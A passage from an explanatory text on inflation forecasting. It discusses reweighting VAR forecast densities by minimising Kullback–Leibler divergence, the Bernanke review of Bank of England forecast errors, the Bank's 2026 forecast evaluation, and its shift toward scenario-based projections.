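| 1.5–2.0% | 0.06 | 0.263 | −1.48 |
| 2.0–2.5% | 0.23 | 0.338 | −0.39 |
| 2.5–3.0% | 0.36 | 0.178 | +0.70 |
| 3.0–3.5% | 0.25 | 0.055 | +1.51 |
| Above 3.5% | 0.09 | 0.019 | +1.56 |

The Bank's median was 2.78% and the VAR's was about 2.15%. One reason for the gap is that the VAR's estimate of the long-run mean of inflation was about 2.2%, below the Bank's target of 2.5% at the time, and the VAR forecast a return to that mean within a year. The Bank also had information on the current quarter that was not in the VAR, and the Bank's forecast assumed a constant interest rate.

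Cogley and colleagues did not recommend using the VAR alone, because they thought it had too many parameters to forecast well. They suggested adjusting it to include outside information. If $Y_i$ is one of the VAR's simulated paths, its new weight is proportional to

$$\exp\left(\gamma'g(Y_i)\right),$$

where $g(Y_i)$ contains features of the path, such as inflation four quarters ahead, and $\gamma$ makes their weighted averages match the outside forecast. Of all the reweightings that achieve the match, this one has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original density.

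The divergence measures how far the outside forecast is from the model's. Adjusting the model's density so that long-run inflation equals the 2.5% target gave a divergence of 0.12. Matching the Bank's means one and two years ahead gave 0.50, and matching its variances as well gave 0.68. If this last density were correct, a forecaster who used the unadjusted VAR would lose 0.68 in expected log score over the whole path. Cogley and colleagues considered this adjustment severe and thought the Bank should be able to support it with other evidence.

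The same technique can give a small model a better starting point. Knotek and Zaman cite Krüger, Clark and Ravazzolo, who adjusted VAR forecasts to match outside nowcasts. Matching both the means and the variances of the nowcasts improved density forecasts for later quarters too, especially for inflation.

### The Bernanke review and after

British inflation reached 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's forecasts from mid-2021. The Bank commissioned a review from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who reported in 2024. According to the summary in *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026), he found that the Bank's accuracy had worsened during the pandemic and the inflation that followed, but about as much as that of other forecasters and central banks. He recommended that staff regularly identify large errors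 and their causes, particularly errors that did not come from surprises in the Bank's standard assumptions, such as its assumptions about energy prices.

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) is part of its response to the Bernanke review. Staff compared the Bank's forecasts with those of an AR model, a Bayesian VAR, the Bank's structural model without judgement, and a survey of outside forecasters. None would have beaten the Bank over the past decade. Like Bernanke, staff used the comparison to separate bad luck from bad forecasting, since an energy shock makes every forecaster's errors larger. They estimate that energy prices explain about half of the error at the peak. But the Bank's medium-term inflation forecasts were also repeatedly too low after 2022, and energy and other outside shocks don't fully explain this.

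This is good evidence that issued forecasts can match or beat a simple AR, but it doesn't show that a large structural model is better at short horizons, because the Bank relies on statistical models for the first two quarters. For inflation, it prefers a set of unobserved components regressions for detailed parts of the price index, which are closely related to UC-SV. Accuracy is only one reason for simplicity. *Forecasting for monetary policy* notes that central banks often keep models simple so that they can explain how the economy responds to policy.

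The Bank's three criteria were accuracy, lack of bias, and efficient use of available information. All three concern point forecasts, so we can't tell from the comparison who would have had the best average log score.

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) argue that slow reactions also contributed to the Bank's errors. A run of large, growing errors in the same direction suggests that the trend has changed, and a forecaster can use those errors to estimate the new trend. They found that doing so quickly would have substantially improved on the Bank's forecasts for 2021–2024. UC-SV similarly adjusts its trend after each surprise. But Castle and colleagues tested their method on an episode they already knew, and a method that reacts quickly to a change in trend can also react to a temporary shock.

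The Bank has since put more weight on scenarios. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for February presented them alongside a central projection, partly to help the committee judge how different policy responses would work. Reuters (2026) reported that in April the Bank replaced its single forecast with three scenarios because of uncertainty about the Iran war. In the least inflationary scenario, inflation peaks at a little over 3.5% at the end of 2026. To calculate a log score for such a forecast, an evaluator would need a probability for each scenario and a density for inflation within it.
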